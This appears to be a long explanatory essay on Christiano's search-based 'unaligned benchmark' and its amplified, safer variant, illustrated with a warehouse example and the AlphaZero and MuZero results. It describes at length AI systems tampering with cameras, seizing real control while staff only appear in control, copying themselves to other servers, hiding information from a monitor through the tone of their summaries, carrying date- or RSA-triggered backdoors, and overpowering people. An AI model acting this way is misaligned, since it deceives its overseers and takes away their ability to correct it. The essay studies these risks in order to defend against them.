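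The program then *expands* the tree by adding the new situation, which in Christiano's design comes from the world model. It *evaluates* the situation by running the network once, which gives an estimated value and a probability for each possible next action. Suppose the value is 0.90, because the route from dock B to the freezer is clear. Finally, the program *backs up* the result along the path it took. Dock B now has two visits and an average value of 0.76. Its bonus falls to 0.17, but its total rises to 0.93, so the next simulation will try it again.

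AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 such simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose a move with probabilities based on the visit counts. If 100 simulations in the warehouse give dock A 20 visits, dock B 75 and the yard 5, the search assigns dock B a probability of 75%, up from the policy's initial 25%.

These search probabilities become the policy's training target. In Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, AlphaZero's network minimises

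$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1), $v$ is the result the network predicted, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ contains the search probabilities and $\mathbf{p}$ the policy's own. The last term discourages large weights $\theta$. For the truck, the middle term is 1.26 before training and would fall to 0.69 if the policy matched the search exactly. The next time a similar truck arrives, the policy recommends dock B immediately, and the search can spend its simulations on what to do afterwards. Christiano described this process in October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The policy learns to bypass the expensive search, its improvement makes the search more powerful, and the policy chases a moving target.

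Christiano changed one part of AlphaZero's method for the benchmark. AlphaZero's value function learns to predict who won, but running a warehouse has no final result, so the benchmark's value function learns to predict the search's own estimate. A reader of Christiano's 2017 post remarked that in Go someone eventually wins, which keeps the policy from departing from reality entirely. In the benchmark, only the reward model can prevent this.

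### Why a larger version might outcompete people

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger at Go. Silver and colleagues measured its strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. When AlphaGo Zero's network simply played the move to which it gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, below the 3,739 of the program that beat Lee Sedol. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

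The method also worked well in games other than Go. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and then played 100 games against it without losing. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but its network directed the search to promising positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game-playing program could be both general and strong.

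Christiano's design acts in the world instead of on a Go board, and it aims for human approval instead of a win. He thought it might outcompete humans because, with very powerful networks, it could search intelligently through long sequences of actions. A company that searched for plans this way might find a supplier, a route or a legal argument that no human planner would think of, just as AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that professionals had never played.

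Planning is much harder for the benchmark than for AlphaZero, which knew the rules of chess perfectly and played 44 million training games. Nobody can run a warehouse 44 million times, so the benchmark has to plan in a learned model, whose errors can compound. If each predicted step had a 99% chance of being right, a hundred-step plan would have only a 37% chance of being right at every step.

Some evidence on this came 20 months after Christiano's post, when *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which matched AlphaZero in the board games without being given the rules. In Go, its learned model was as useful for planning as a perfect one, even in searches a hundred times longer than those in training. MuZero also set a new record on a set of 57 Atari games, but extra search helped much less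 there than in Go, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

MuZero also predicts only what its planning needs (rewards, values and good actions) and does not have to reconstruct what the screen will show. Christiano's world model has to predict whole observations, which is harder, because people have to look at them. MuZero supports his claim that search in a learned model can be very strong, but the Atari results suggest that in a messier environment more search may help little until the model improves.

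### Rewarding control and rewarding good outcomes

In Go, a stronger search makes a better player. AlexMennen (2018) observes in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people judge a Go program on a single axis and often see no difference between its capability and its alignment. In the warehouse, capability and alignment differ because the reward model predicts what looks good to the manager.

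While the plans are simple, the manager can judge the actions themselves: moving fast-selling goods to the dock makes sense, and parking a pallet in front of a camera does not. Christiano expected that as the system improved, people would no longer understand the reasons for many of its actions. The manager would then have to judge a plan by its consequences, which she sees only through cameras and stock counts.

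Christiano considered two things the manager might reward. The first is people staying in control. A plan would score well if the staff could still give orders and stop the machines, and could leave the harder questions about what they want for later. But the manager can tell only whether people appear and feel in control. To know whether they really are, she would have to know that their information is accurate, that they understand their situation and that the system carries out their instructions faithfully. This is very hard to establish even when one group of people works for another.

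Even a small gap between real and apparent control would matter, because real control helps the system to score well. A system that controls the cameras, the reports and the stop button can keep producing attractive observations for years without anyone switching it off. The search would therefore favour plans that give the system real control while the staff only appear to have it. The manager could look further ahead in the simulation, to a moment when the staff try to use their control, and check whether they get what they want. But she would then have to judge the outcome herself, which rewarding control was meant to avoid.

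The other option is to reward good outcomes directly. This requires people to evaluate the whole world, possibly in a distant future that depends on many decisions they have not made yet. They would judge it from predicted observations, and Christiano was confident that looking appealing on a screen is not the same as being good. He thought the gap between the two was already large and expected it to grow.

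Both options give the system a reason to interfere with its sensors. Running the warehouse well requires getting thousands of things right, while making it look well run only requires controlling a few video feeds. What reaches a sensor is far less constrained than the state of the world, so the search will usually find a better-looking result by controlling the sensor. Christiano thought it would be hopeless to rely on a person to understand the whole of a complicated plan and object to the step that corrupts the camera. Even an AI of human ability could cooperate with an outside attacker who tampers with the sensor, or copy itself to another server and arrange the tampering from there. The search looks for whatever scores well, so it applies the system's full planning ability to finding such plans.

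One small demonstration is a grid world where an agent can block a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. Normally the camera ends the episode after the first box, so blocking it lets the agent earn a second point. The agent would have to spend more than 100 extra steps for this to lower its score, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

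Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best behaviour for agents that plan different numbers of steps ahead, with guidance from an overseer. When the guidance was noisy, agents that planned very few steps ahead failed at the task, those that planned somewhat further did it as intended, and those that planned furthest blocked the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the original team's released data to report results for a version with a neural network, where ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the agent cheating in 91.5% of cases and behaving as intended in 7.7%. The designers made the exploit easy to reach, so these rates don't measure how common such exploits are in real workplaces. But the experiments show that an agent can become more dangerous by planning further ahead, with no change in its reward.

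In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected them based on the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that an applicant's nationality predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, where the monitor didn't detect it. The model described the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others.

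The monitor did not drive the model to hide the information, although this looks like the covert plan that Christiano feared. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality. They suspect that it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

### A search that finds the corrupted sensor

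The following numbers are invented, but they show how the amount of search affects the risk. Suppose that honest plans for the warehouse score at most 0.90, because some orders are always late. One plan in 10,000 corrupts the camera feed and scores 0.99. If the system draws $n$ plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score, the chance that it finds a corrupting plan is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n.$$

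This is about 1% for 100 plans and more than 99.99% for 100,000. To see the effect on performance, suppose also that honest scores equal the plans' real values and are spread evenly between 0 and 0.90, and that a corrupting plan has a real value of 0.

| Plans searched | Chance of finding a corrupting plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Its average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
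| 100 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Searching more plans makes the warehouse run better, up to about 100 plans. Beyond that, the scores keep rising while the real value collapses, and a manager who sees only the scores has no reason to stop. Heath's summary of experiments by Gao and colleagues describes a similar pattern. As a system optimises harder against a learned reward model, its performance on the trusted "gold-standard" reward that the model approximates first rises and then falls.

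Limiting the search to 100 plans seems like an easy solution in this example only because good honest plans are common. If plans close to 0.90 were as rare as the corrupting ones, a search over 100 plans would miss both kinds 98% of the time, while a competitor that searched 100,000 would almost certainly find both. The same search finds both brilliant and corrupting plans, so a developer can't remove the danger by searching less without losing some capability.

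The example assumes that the system can consider corrupting plans and that its world model correctly predicts what the corrupted camera would show. Without that prediction, the search would have no basis for preferring those plans. The example also assumes that the reward model scores the picture without taking into account how it was produced, and that nobody vetoes the plan. A filter that caught 99% of corrupting plans would cut the chance of at least one getting through in a search over 100,000 plans from near certainty to 9.5%. But in a search over ten million, the chance would return to near certainty unless the filter also improved.

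The example also draws its plans independently at random, whereas tree search concentrates on the actions the policy recommends. If the policy gives a corrupting action a very low probability, the search may never try it, which makes the real system safer than the example. However, AlphaZero adds random noise to these probabilities during training to explore unusual moves. If the search tries the action even once and it looks good, the search will return to it, and training on the visit counts then leads the policy to recommend it in future.

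AlphaZero's tree search has some protection against mistaken evaluations because it averages many of them. Silver and colleagues point out that errors in its network therefore tend to cancel out, while traditional chess search passes the largest error up to the root of the tree. Averaging doesn't help after a plan corrupts the camera, because every later observation shows the same false picture and the errors all point in the same direction.

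### Goals that fit the training data

A perfect reward model would not make the system safe, because the reward affects the networks only through the situations that arise in training. The policy determines which actions the search explores, and the value function rates situations that the search can't simulate to the end. If they encode the wrong goals, a powerful search will pursue those goals.

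Christiano expected a very large number of networks with wrong goals to perform well in training. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no in 1,020 kinds of situation, and training covers 1,000 of them. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to answer in the other 20, and all of them fit the training data equally well. Training doesn't choose among them at random and may favour simpler networks, so the chance of getting the right one need not be one in a million. But Christiano worried that simplicity might not favour the right goals either. What people want is complicated, and he thought it quite likely that a mixture of rough rules that go along with high scores would be easier for a network to pursue. He compared this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures with a very rich set of other goals.

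In the warehouse, empty docks tend to accompany high scores, so the network may come to treat empty docks as a goal. At first this lowers its score, for example when it clears a dock by sending away a truck that the manager wanted. The network can correct the mistake by changing its goal to match hers more closely, or it can keep the goal and learn that satisfying her leads to more empty docks in the long run. Either way, it now accepts the truck and receives the same score. Christiano expected training to produce some of both changes, resulting in a model with somewhat wrong goals and an instrumental desire to appear helpful.

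Such a model behaves well as long as good behaviour serves its goals. It may stop when it meets a situation unlike any in training, or when the staff can no longer correct it. If thousands of warehouses run copies of one network, the copies may all fail at about the same time. Christiano described the result as effectively a conflict between people and the systems they had built, much as a virus can put people in conflict with their own computers. If the systems had important responsibilities or were much more intelligent than unaided humans, people might not be able to recover.

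AlphaZero depends on its training data in a milder way. Its search needs accurate values for the positions it considers, and Trudeau (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, notes that the accuracy of these values depends on which positions came up in training. But wrong values in unfamiliar positions make the program less skilled, whereas Christiano feared a system that remains highly skilled in unfamiliar situations and uses that skill for another purpose. The results from Go don't show that this happens, or that a network would be helpful only as a means to another end.

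### Errors that come within reach

The reward model can also mispredict the manager's scores. In the invented example, she would have given the corrupted video 0.99 because it would have fooled her. But a network that accurately predicts her scores for every video it has seen might also give 0.99 to a screen of coloured static, which she would score 0. Christiano based this concern on adversarial examples, inputs that researchers alter slightly so that a network misclassifies them. He took these as evidence that networks often behave very strangely on inputs unlike their training data, and that the problem is hard to correct.

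A system that is strong in normal use can still make such errors. Gwern's *'AlphaGo' directory* lists a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs". An adversarial policy is a player trained to exploit one particular opponent's mistakes. The benchmark's search exploits the reward model's mistakes in the same way, because it looks for whatever inputs the reward model rates highest.

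Some strange inputs are riskier than others, because the system can benefit only from those it can bring about. On its first day, the warehouse software can only move pallets and place orders, which limits what its cameras can show. It would need control over the cameras to fill the screens with static, and control over the building to stop the staff from repairing the cameras. So even if the reward model's errors are no worse on average than random ones, the system can reach them only by gaining enough influence to choose its own observations.

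The design partly remedies this by showing people the system's most promising sequences. The manager would see the static, score it 0, and add the case to the training data. Christiano therefore thought the problem would be serious only if the reward model proved really hard to fix. But the remedy works only for mistakes the manager can recognise, so it would reinforce the 0.99 she gave the corrupted video. To address this, Christiano proposed giving the human judges AI assistance.

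If developers can't correct the reward model, they may try to stop the system from interfering with its observations. They could put the cameras behind locked panels, train the system again, and add an alarm when it gets past the locks. Each round removes one way of tampering but not the incentive to tamper. Christiano feared that, after enough rounds, developers might train a system that could control its observations only by physically overpowering people, and that would do so.

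## The aligned version and the conditions for it to keep up

In the same post, Christiano sketches a safe version of the benchmark with three changes. The developer builds the world model by amplification, so that its predictions trace back to steps a person could follow. She also builds the reward model by amplification, using the same representations. Finally, she adds worst-case training, which is supposed to ensure that no input, however unusual, makes the policy behave very badly.

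The aligned system still searches over sequences of actions, so it could still find good plans for the warehouse that people would be unlikely to think of, as AlphaGo did with Move 37. Christiano was betting that a search over outcomes is acceptable if the models it uses are trustworthy.

### Building a world model from small judgments

Suppose the warehouse manager has to predict on Thursday how many orders will leave late on Friday. She has ten minutes, which isn't long enough to read the log, so she divides the question among three assistants. One finds that 400 orders are due. Another works out that the packers finish 38 orders an hour over a ten-hour day. The third finds that a truck of frozen food will block the packing lane for an hour. The manager combines these answers. The packers can finish 342 orders in the nine hours left, so she predicts that 58 will be late. This is amplification,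 because she and her assistants together give a better answer than she could alone.

The team is far too slow for a search that needs thousands of predictions. The developer therefore collects many such questions with the team's answers and trains a network to produce the answers directly, a step called distillation. In the next round, copies of the network replace the assistants, and the manager can ask them harder sub-questions, such as when the frozen truck will really arrive. If every question splits into three, an answer after four rounds draws on 81 elementary questions, although the network gives it in one step. AlphaGo Zero improved by alternating the same two steps, with tree search in place of the team.

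The benchmark's world model might also predict 58 late orders, but nobody could find out why. If the amplified model is wrong, the manager can split the question again and find the faulty step. This difference matters more in the example of the parked pallet. To predict that a camera will show a clean, motionless picture, the team has to work out that a pallet will be standing in front of the lens. A reward model built on the same representations can take the pallet into account, whereas the benchmark's judges see only the picture. Christiano later studied whether people can always get at such facts, a problem he called universality.

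### What would make the safe version fall behind

Christiano gave three conditions for the safe version to be competitive: amplification must produce predictions at least as good as those of a network trained directly on the data, worst-case training must not reduce average performance much, and amplification must not add much overhead.

The condition on predictions fails if the data contain useful patterns that no team could find by reasoning in steps. For example, a network trained on years of video might learn to predict a forklift's breakdown from a slight change in the way it turns. If nobody can state that rule or find it by splitting up the question, only the unaligned system will predict the breakdown. The aligned system's search will then plan a day's work that relies on the forklift.

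In 2020 Christiano proposed a way to learn from more data than anyone can read. The developer looks for a set of written notes, $Z$, that would help a person predict the data, and chooses the notes that maximise

$$\log P(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, Z)$$

where $P(Z)$ is how plausible a person finds the notes in themselves, and $P(y \mid x, Z)$ is the probability that a person who takes the notes as given would assign to the outcome $y$ in situation $x$. A network learns to predict these human judgments, so nobody has to make all of them.

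Suppose one set of notes contains only common sense. Its plausibility is 0.5, and people using it give each day's actual outcome a probability of 0.60. Another set adds an odd theory about how ferry timetables delay deliveries. Its plausibility is only 0.01, but it raises the probability to 0.65. After 20 days, the common-sense notes score −10.9 and the notes with the ferry theory score −13.2. After 200 days, the notes with the ferry theory are ahead, with −90.8 against −102.9, so the system has learned something from the data that its users would not have guessed, in a form they can read.

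Christiano saw two obstacles to making this competitive. Searching for good notes while training a network to use them looks harder than training a network on the data directly. And a person who has read some notes may make worse predictions than someone who has practised on the data for years, let alone a network. He hoped to let the notes grow into something like a library, which people would consult through AI assistants and another network would store implicitly. He was excited about the idea, but said the post was nowhere near a convincing argument that it was feasible.

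Worst-case training would reduce average performance too much if a system could be safe on every input only by being timid on most of them. Software that never moves a pallet, for example, would avoid doing anything terrible but would also do no useful work. Christiano therefore aimed to exclude only "malign" failures, in which a system uses its intelligence against people, and to tolerate honest mistakes. Software that sends a truck to the wrong dock has made an honest mistake, but it would be malign if it hid the error from the manager. If a network can easily avoid malign behaviour and needs nearly all its capacity for useful work, the restriction should reduce performance only slightly. The loss could be large if malign behaviour is hard to separate from useful work, for instance because good planning relies on the same skills as deceiving people.

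Amplification adds computation mostly during training, since the distilled network answers in one step. Suppose an amplified training example needs ten times the computation of an ordinary one. If these examples account for 5% of the rival's training computation, the total rises by 45%. If they account for all of it, the total rises tenfold, which means a delay of 17 months at the growth rate assumed earlier. A slower world model would also reduce how much the finished system can search. If each prediction took three times as long, a search with time for 1,600 simulations would have time for only 533.

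### What would make it unsafe

Christiano called safety "more subtle", partly because he had not settled on a definition of the "bad" behaviour he wanted to exclude. His leading candidate was incorrigible behaviour, which roughly means resisting correction by people. His conditions for safety were that worst-case training rules out bad behaviour, that amplification can produce a reward model that encourages good behaviour, and that a search built from parts that don't behave badly gives acceptable results.

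The search needs its own condition because a policy, a value function and two models might each be harmless, yet a search that combines them can evaluate plans that none of them would have produced alone. In the invented example with the corrupted camera, the search found a harmful plan because it evaluated so many. A definition of "bad" has to be strict enough to prevent this, but a trained network must still be able to satisfy it.

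### Inputs that nobody can write down

The simplest form of worst-case training is adversarial training. A second network, the adversary, looks for inputs on which the policy misbehaves, and the developer trains the policy to behave well on those inputs. Christiano objected that there may always be more failures to find. He imagined that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. At that rate, a year of searching would find 23 failures and a second year only one more, while the world would keep producing far more unusual situations than that.

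An adversary cannot produce some inputs. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is quicker than finding the two factors from 8,051 alone. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest, is also the product of two primes, and nobody had found them when Christiano used it as an example. Suppose a policy runs the warehouse perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, and then behaves badly. An adversary might understand this policy completely and still be unable to make it misbehave, because the adversary would have to factor the number first. If somebody later publishes the factors, the policy will act against its users once it sees them.

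Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe an input without producing it. The adversary could propose "a situation in which the policy sees the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer with insight into how the policy works could judge what the policy would do. Hubinger, who developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, calls such a description a pseudo-input. Pseudo-inputs have to make failures easy for the adversary to find, but it must still be possible for a policy to pass, so the adversary can't be allowed to propose "a situation in which the policy floods the building", which every policy would fail.

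Hubinger's remedy was to weight each description by how likely it is to come true. For a description $\alpha$, the risk is roughly

$$P(\alpha) \times P(\text{bad behaviour} \mid \alpha).$$

If the factors have a 30% chance of appearing during the policy's working life, and the policy would certainly misbehave on seeing them, the penalty is 0.30. A sound policy would flood the building only in a situation so improbable that the penalty is close to zero. The approach depends on an overseer who can estimate both probabilities. Because the overseer is partly built from the network under examination, a deceptive network may corrupt those estimates.

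The contrived number stands for a large family of signals that are easier to recognise than to fake. Hubinger's more ordinary example is the date, because a policy trained on text up to a certain year could behave well until it reads something later. He also considered a policy that misbehaves at random. If it has behaved well in $m$ training situations and will face $n$ more of exactly the same kind, and every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure is

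$$\frac{n}{m + n + 1}.$$

After a million good decisions in training, the formula gives about 1% for the next 10,000 decisions and 50% for the next million. But it doesn't apply to a policy that looks for the date or the factors, because that policy can tell training from deployment.

One reader of Christiano's example suggested letting the adversary edit the policy's internals, turning "misbehave if you see the factors" into "misbehave". The reader admitted that this might wrongly flag an innocent policy that contained similar machinery for predicting a dishonest opponent. Another reader replied that a policy could hide the rule in a tangled form. Nobody in the exchange offered a method that handled both problems.

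### What an agent gives up without the search

Christiano could have removed the search and let the amplified system act directly. Neither an imitative agent nor an approval-directed one searches for the result that looks best, so neither has the benchmark's reason to take over the cameras.

The imitative agent is limited to plans the team would have made, and the approval-directed agent is limited to plans the team can recognise in advance as good. The aligned benchmark keeps the search, so it can find better plans, but their safety depends on the models and the worst-case training.

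The choice between imitation and approval also arises in amplification's distillation step, where the network can learn either to reproduce the team's answers or to give answers the team approves of. In early 2020 Hubinger argued for imitation. He proposed a test: imagine a network that does perfectly on its training objective, and ask whether it would at least be trying to do what people want. A perfect imitator is equivalent to a tree of people who consult one another, which one can reason about. With approval, the tree also contains networks trying to win the approval of the people above them, and people approve of many things for bad reasons. Hubinger did not think it would help to have the judges write their own answers first and then rate how close the network came, since seeing its answer might still sway them.

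Christiano and the research organisation Ought had moved towards training with approval. According to a summary of a 2019 email exchange, he worried about what happens when the team becomes more capable than the network can be. Suppose the team clears an aisle in the morning because its plan uses the space at noon. A network that can copy only the first step will clear the aisle and leave it empty. If it is rewarded for approval instead, it can choose a simpler plan that it can finish. The writer who summarised the exchange suggested that the team could deliberately simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child.

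Another researcher told Hubinger that, to solve many problems, people might need to search for the answer they would most approve of as well as split the problem up. Imitating those people would then bring the dangerous search back. Another critic pointed out that the tree of people is trivially safe if its instructions allow only simple arithmetic, so calling it aligned means little without saying how capable it has to be. Hubinger conceded this and restated his view, saying that with careful instructions the tree is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

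### Yudkowsky's challenges

Five days after Christiano published the benchmark, Yudkowsky wrote down his doubts about amplification, which *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* prints with Christiano's replies. He asked Christiano to imagine agents who each work for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks, without mechanically running a program that none of them understands. If they did run such a program, he argued, their good intentions would have no influence on it.

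Christiano answered that he had never claimed that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents free of them, combine the agents in ways that don't introduce any, and repeat. He agreed that if the combination began to optimise for something else, "we're back to square one". He thought their real disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be divided, and hoped to find simple tasks on which they predicted different results. The condition on predictions also depends on how far the work can be divided. The forecast of late orders is easy to divide, but the forklift's turning may be indivisible.

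Yudkowsky also doubted that imitation could be good enough. An exact imitation of a good person would be as trustworthy as that person, but imitating someone exactly takes more ability than beating them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a Go master than one whose games a scholar cannot distinguish from the master's. A network able to imitate people perfectly would already be dangerously powerful, and a less perfect one would not be guaranteed to be as trustworthy as the person it imitates. It is also easy to verify that a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but much harder to verify that it does nothing else, such as sending secret radio signals through the computer's memory.

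Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He relied instead on worst-case training and on an overseer that was smarter than the network being trained and had access to its internal workings. If either proved impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". The whole plan therefore depends on two unsolved problems. Christiano defended it by arguing that other approaches to alignment would run into the same problems.

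Yudkowsky thought the comparison with AlphaGo failed because the rules of Go decide who has won, while amplified human judgment has no outside standard to correct it. Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he expected people to eventually reach good enough answers. In the aligned benchmark, the lack of an outside standard is a bigger problem for the reward model than for the forecasts. A forecast can be checked against Friday's figures, but there is no comparable way to check whether the reward model rewards the right things.

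### How much slowdown is too much

One scheme Christiano had mentioned to Yudkowsky would train a million networks and discard the unfaithful ones. Yudkowsky said he could take a twentyfold slowdown seriously, but not a millionfold one. Christiano, who had by then become pessimistic about the scheme, thought "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". In his 2022 estimate, by contrast, he thought the world might tolerate a delay long enough for a tenfold overhead. At the growth rate assumed earlier, a twentyfold overhead means a delay of 22 months, and a millionfold overhead means more than eight and a half years.

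A reader of Christiano's post on AlphaGo Zero doubted that a trustworthy distillation step would come close to these limits. Developers who care only about performance can search every kind of network and training method, while those who need safety can use only the kinds they can check. He imagined OpenAI building a general AI as fast as it could on $10 million a year, and asked how much longer a safe version built by amplification would take. He gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, a 30% chance of at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance of at most a hundred times as long. These are multiples of calendar time, so if the unsafe system took five years, by his estimates the safe one would probably take more than fifty.

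Christiano called his starting assumption a prior and said he knew of no strong evidence either way. His best answer, about average performance, is that if safe networks are common and capable ones are rare, restricting the choice to safe ones excludes little. In 2017 he had given a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that amplification could eventually train benign agents as good as the best of their kind. In *My research methodology*, he later gave a 25–50% chance of finding some strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment.

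### Testing worst-case training

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested part of the second condition in 2022. One of them, Daniel Ziegler, explained in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that he followed Christiano in dividing alignment into two problems, judging a system's actions and preventing rare catastrophes. The experiment addressed rare catastrophes, using injuries in fiction as a harmless substitute. A language model continued stories, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which somebody was injured. People tried to write passages with injuries that the classifier would miss, some using a software tool that suggested changes, and the researchers trained the classifier on those passages.

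The team also wanted to know whether making the model safer made its stories worse. As *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* points out, a model can avoid every injury by having the hero wake up from a dream. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports that the classifier could be very strict without much loss of story quality. Adversarial training raised the time people needed to find a failure with the tool from 13 minutes to 26, and did not reduce the classifier's performance on ordinary stories.

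This result is encouraging about whether an aligned system can keep up, but much less so about safety, since people could still find a failure in under half an hour. The strict threshold also made ordinary failures so rare that it was hard to tell how much the adversarial training had helped. The adversaries had to write real passages, so the experiment did not test the use of descriptions of inputs, which would be needed to catch a policy that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048.

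*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, treats the vulnerability of superhuman systems such as AlphaZero as a sign that worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average performance. Greater skill at Go did not close this gap. The aligned benchmark trains its policy and value function much as AlphaZero does, so it would need worst-case training to close it.

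To test the conditions on predictions and overhead, a developer could train two world models on the same data, one directly and one by amplification, and compare their errors and the resources each required. It would be harder to test whether the amplified reward model's questions were the right ones. In 2026 Anthropic still listed some alignment tasks as hard to supervise, including overseeing systems more capable than their judges and eliciting a model's knowledge. By contrast, public benchmarks already existed for deception and resistance to misuse.

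## Whether an overseer can know what the benchmark knows

Even when the two world models predict equally well, the aligned system could go wrong if the manager who rewards it knows less about its plans than it does. Christiano called the task of preventing this "informed oversight" and illustrated it with plagiarism. An overseer wants an AI to write original stories, but the AI, which has read a great many books, submits a story copied from one of them. The overseer is more intelligent than the AI, but she would have to search every book to find the source, so she rewards the copy as if it were original.

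Arbital's *Informed oversight* states a condition that the overseer fails to meet. Her reward has to be an "efficient" estimate of the story's real value relative to the AI, which roughly means that nothing the AI knows could improve the estimate. Being right on average isn't enough. Suppose a brilliant original story is worth 0.9, a plain original story is worth 0.7, and a copy is worth nothing. If one brilliant story in ten is a copy and the overseer can't tell which, her best estimate for any brilliant story is 0.81. The AI knows when it is copying, and copying still earns it more than writing a plain story. Once more than about 22% of brilliant stories are copies, the best estimate falls below 0.7, and the AI earns more by writing a plain story than by copying or writing a brilliant original. An overseer who can't tell copies from originals therefore has to give up either safety or performance.

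A less intelligent system can know more than its overseer because of how it learned. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters until its actions work, and the network picks up patterns in the data along the way. The overseer can study the same data, but Christiano saw no guarantee that her explicit reasoning would find everything the network found. She also can't rely on the system's record of true statements, because a system with its own goals might make them to earn her trust and exploit it later.

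The computation an overseer needs is a smaller obstacle. Christiano thought the overseer could use ten times as much as the policy, as long as it judged fewer than a tenth of the policy's actions.

### Attributing and comparing beliefs

Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tried to define an overseer who is better informed than the system she oversees. He first had to specify what each of them believes. The overseer may be a person with many AI assistants, and he takes her beliefs to be the answers she gives when asked, for example that there are probably infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two).

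The system may not speak English, or it may hide what it knows, so Christiano allows other ways of finding out what it knows. We can assume that a chess program is trying to win, and work out from its moves what it must believe about the value of a pawn. We can also look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If it outputs 1 for some number, and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, then in some sense it knows that the number is prime.

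Christiano requires the overseer to do better than any set of beliefs that a "reasonable" method of attribution yields. A method is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question will say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but anyone who credits it with knowing the theorem has supplied the knowledge themselves. Christiano had no precise test for reasonableness and called this the biggest source of informality in his definition.

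He also needed a way to compare two sets of beliefs. The overseer's beliefs can't be more accurate on every question, because even learning a true fact makes some beliefs worse. If the manager hears that a truck left the depot on time, she will be more confident that it arrives on time, and she will be further from the truth if it then breaks down. Christiano therefore asked whose beliefs we would trust. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for our own expectations, $\mathbb{E}^O$ for the overseer's and $\mathbb{E}^S$ for those attributed to the system. The overseer "epistemically dominates" the system if

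$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^O, \mathbb{E}^S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}^O[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^O, \mathbb{E}^S)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$ and every simple enough piece of information $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever we learn about what the two of them believe, our best guess about $X$ is what we expect the overseer to believe.

Suppose we learn that the overseer expects 58 late orders and the software forecasts 40. If she dominates the software, we also expect 58. But if the software's forecast lowers our estimate to 50, we think it reflects information she lacks, and the equation fails. The equation also fails for the copied story, which the overseer values at 0.9. If we learned that the AI believed it had copied the story, our own estimate would drop to nearly zero.

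### One system or a whole class

No overseer can dominate every possible system, since there is always a larger one. Christiano therefore let the overseer's resources grow with the system's, and called a family of overseers "universal" if each dominates the systems it is matched with. He wanted the overseer to need only slightly more power than the system. For example, an overseer with a budget of $kn$ might dominate any system with a budget of $n$, for some fixed $k$ greater than 1. Competitiveness requires $k$ to be small, because an overseer that needed 1,000 times the system's resources would be impractical.

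He distinguished an idealised overseer from a practical one. The idealised overseer dominates a whole class of systems, such as everything below a certain complexity, without looking inside any of them. This is possible only with perfect optimisation, which finds the best argument on any question without using any resources. The practical overseer has to dominate only the system she is overseeing, and she can use that system as a hint. If it is a neural network, her assistants might share its weights and see what it computes at every stage of training.

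The idealised version is less realistic, but Christiano focused on it because he didn't expect a practical overseer to be universal unless the corresponding idealised one was. He also thought none of the practical schemes he listed would plausibly be universal without a further mechanism. So even a proof about the idealised case wouldn't give developers an overseer they could build.

The hardest systems to dominate are those that work for reasons nobody knows. Christiano imagined a program that simulates a room with Alice and Bob in it, atom by atom. One could attribute many beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program, although it represents only atoms. To compete, the overseer has to find a "bridging" hypothesis about which atoms make up Alice. Christiano hoped that this would be little harder than finding the simulation itself. He worried more about methods of reasoning that are unlike anything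 people do, where all we know is that they predict well.

### Why such an overseer would give the right reward

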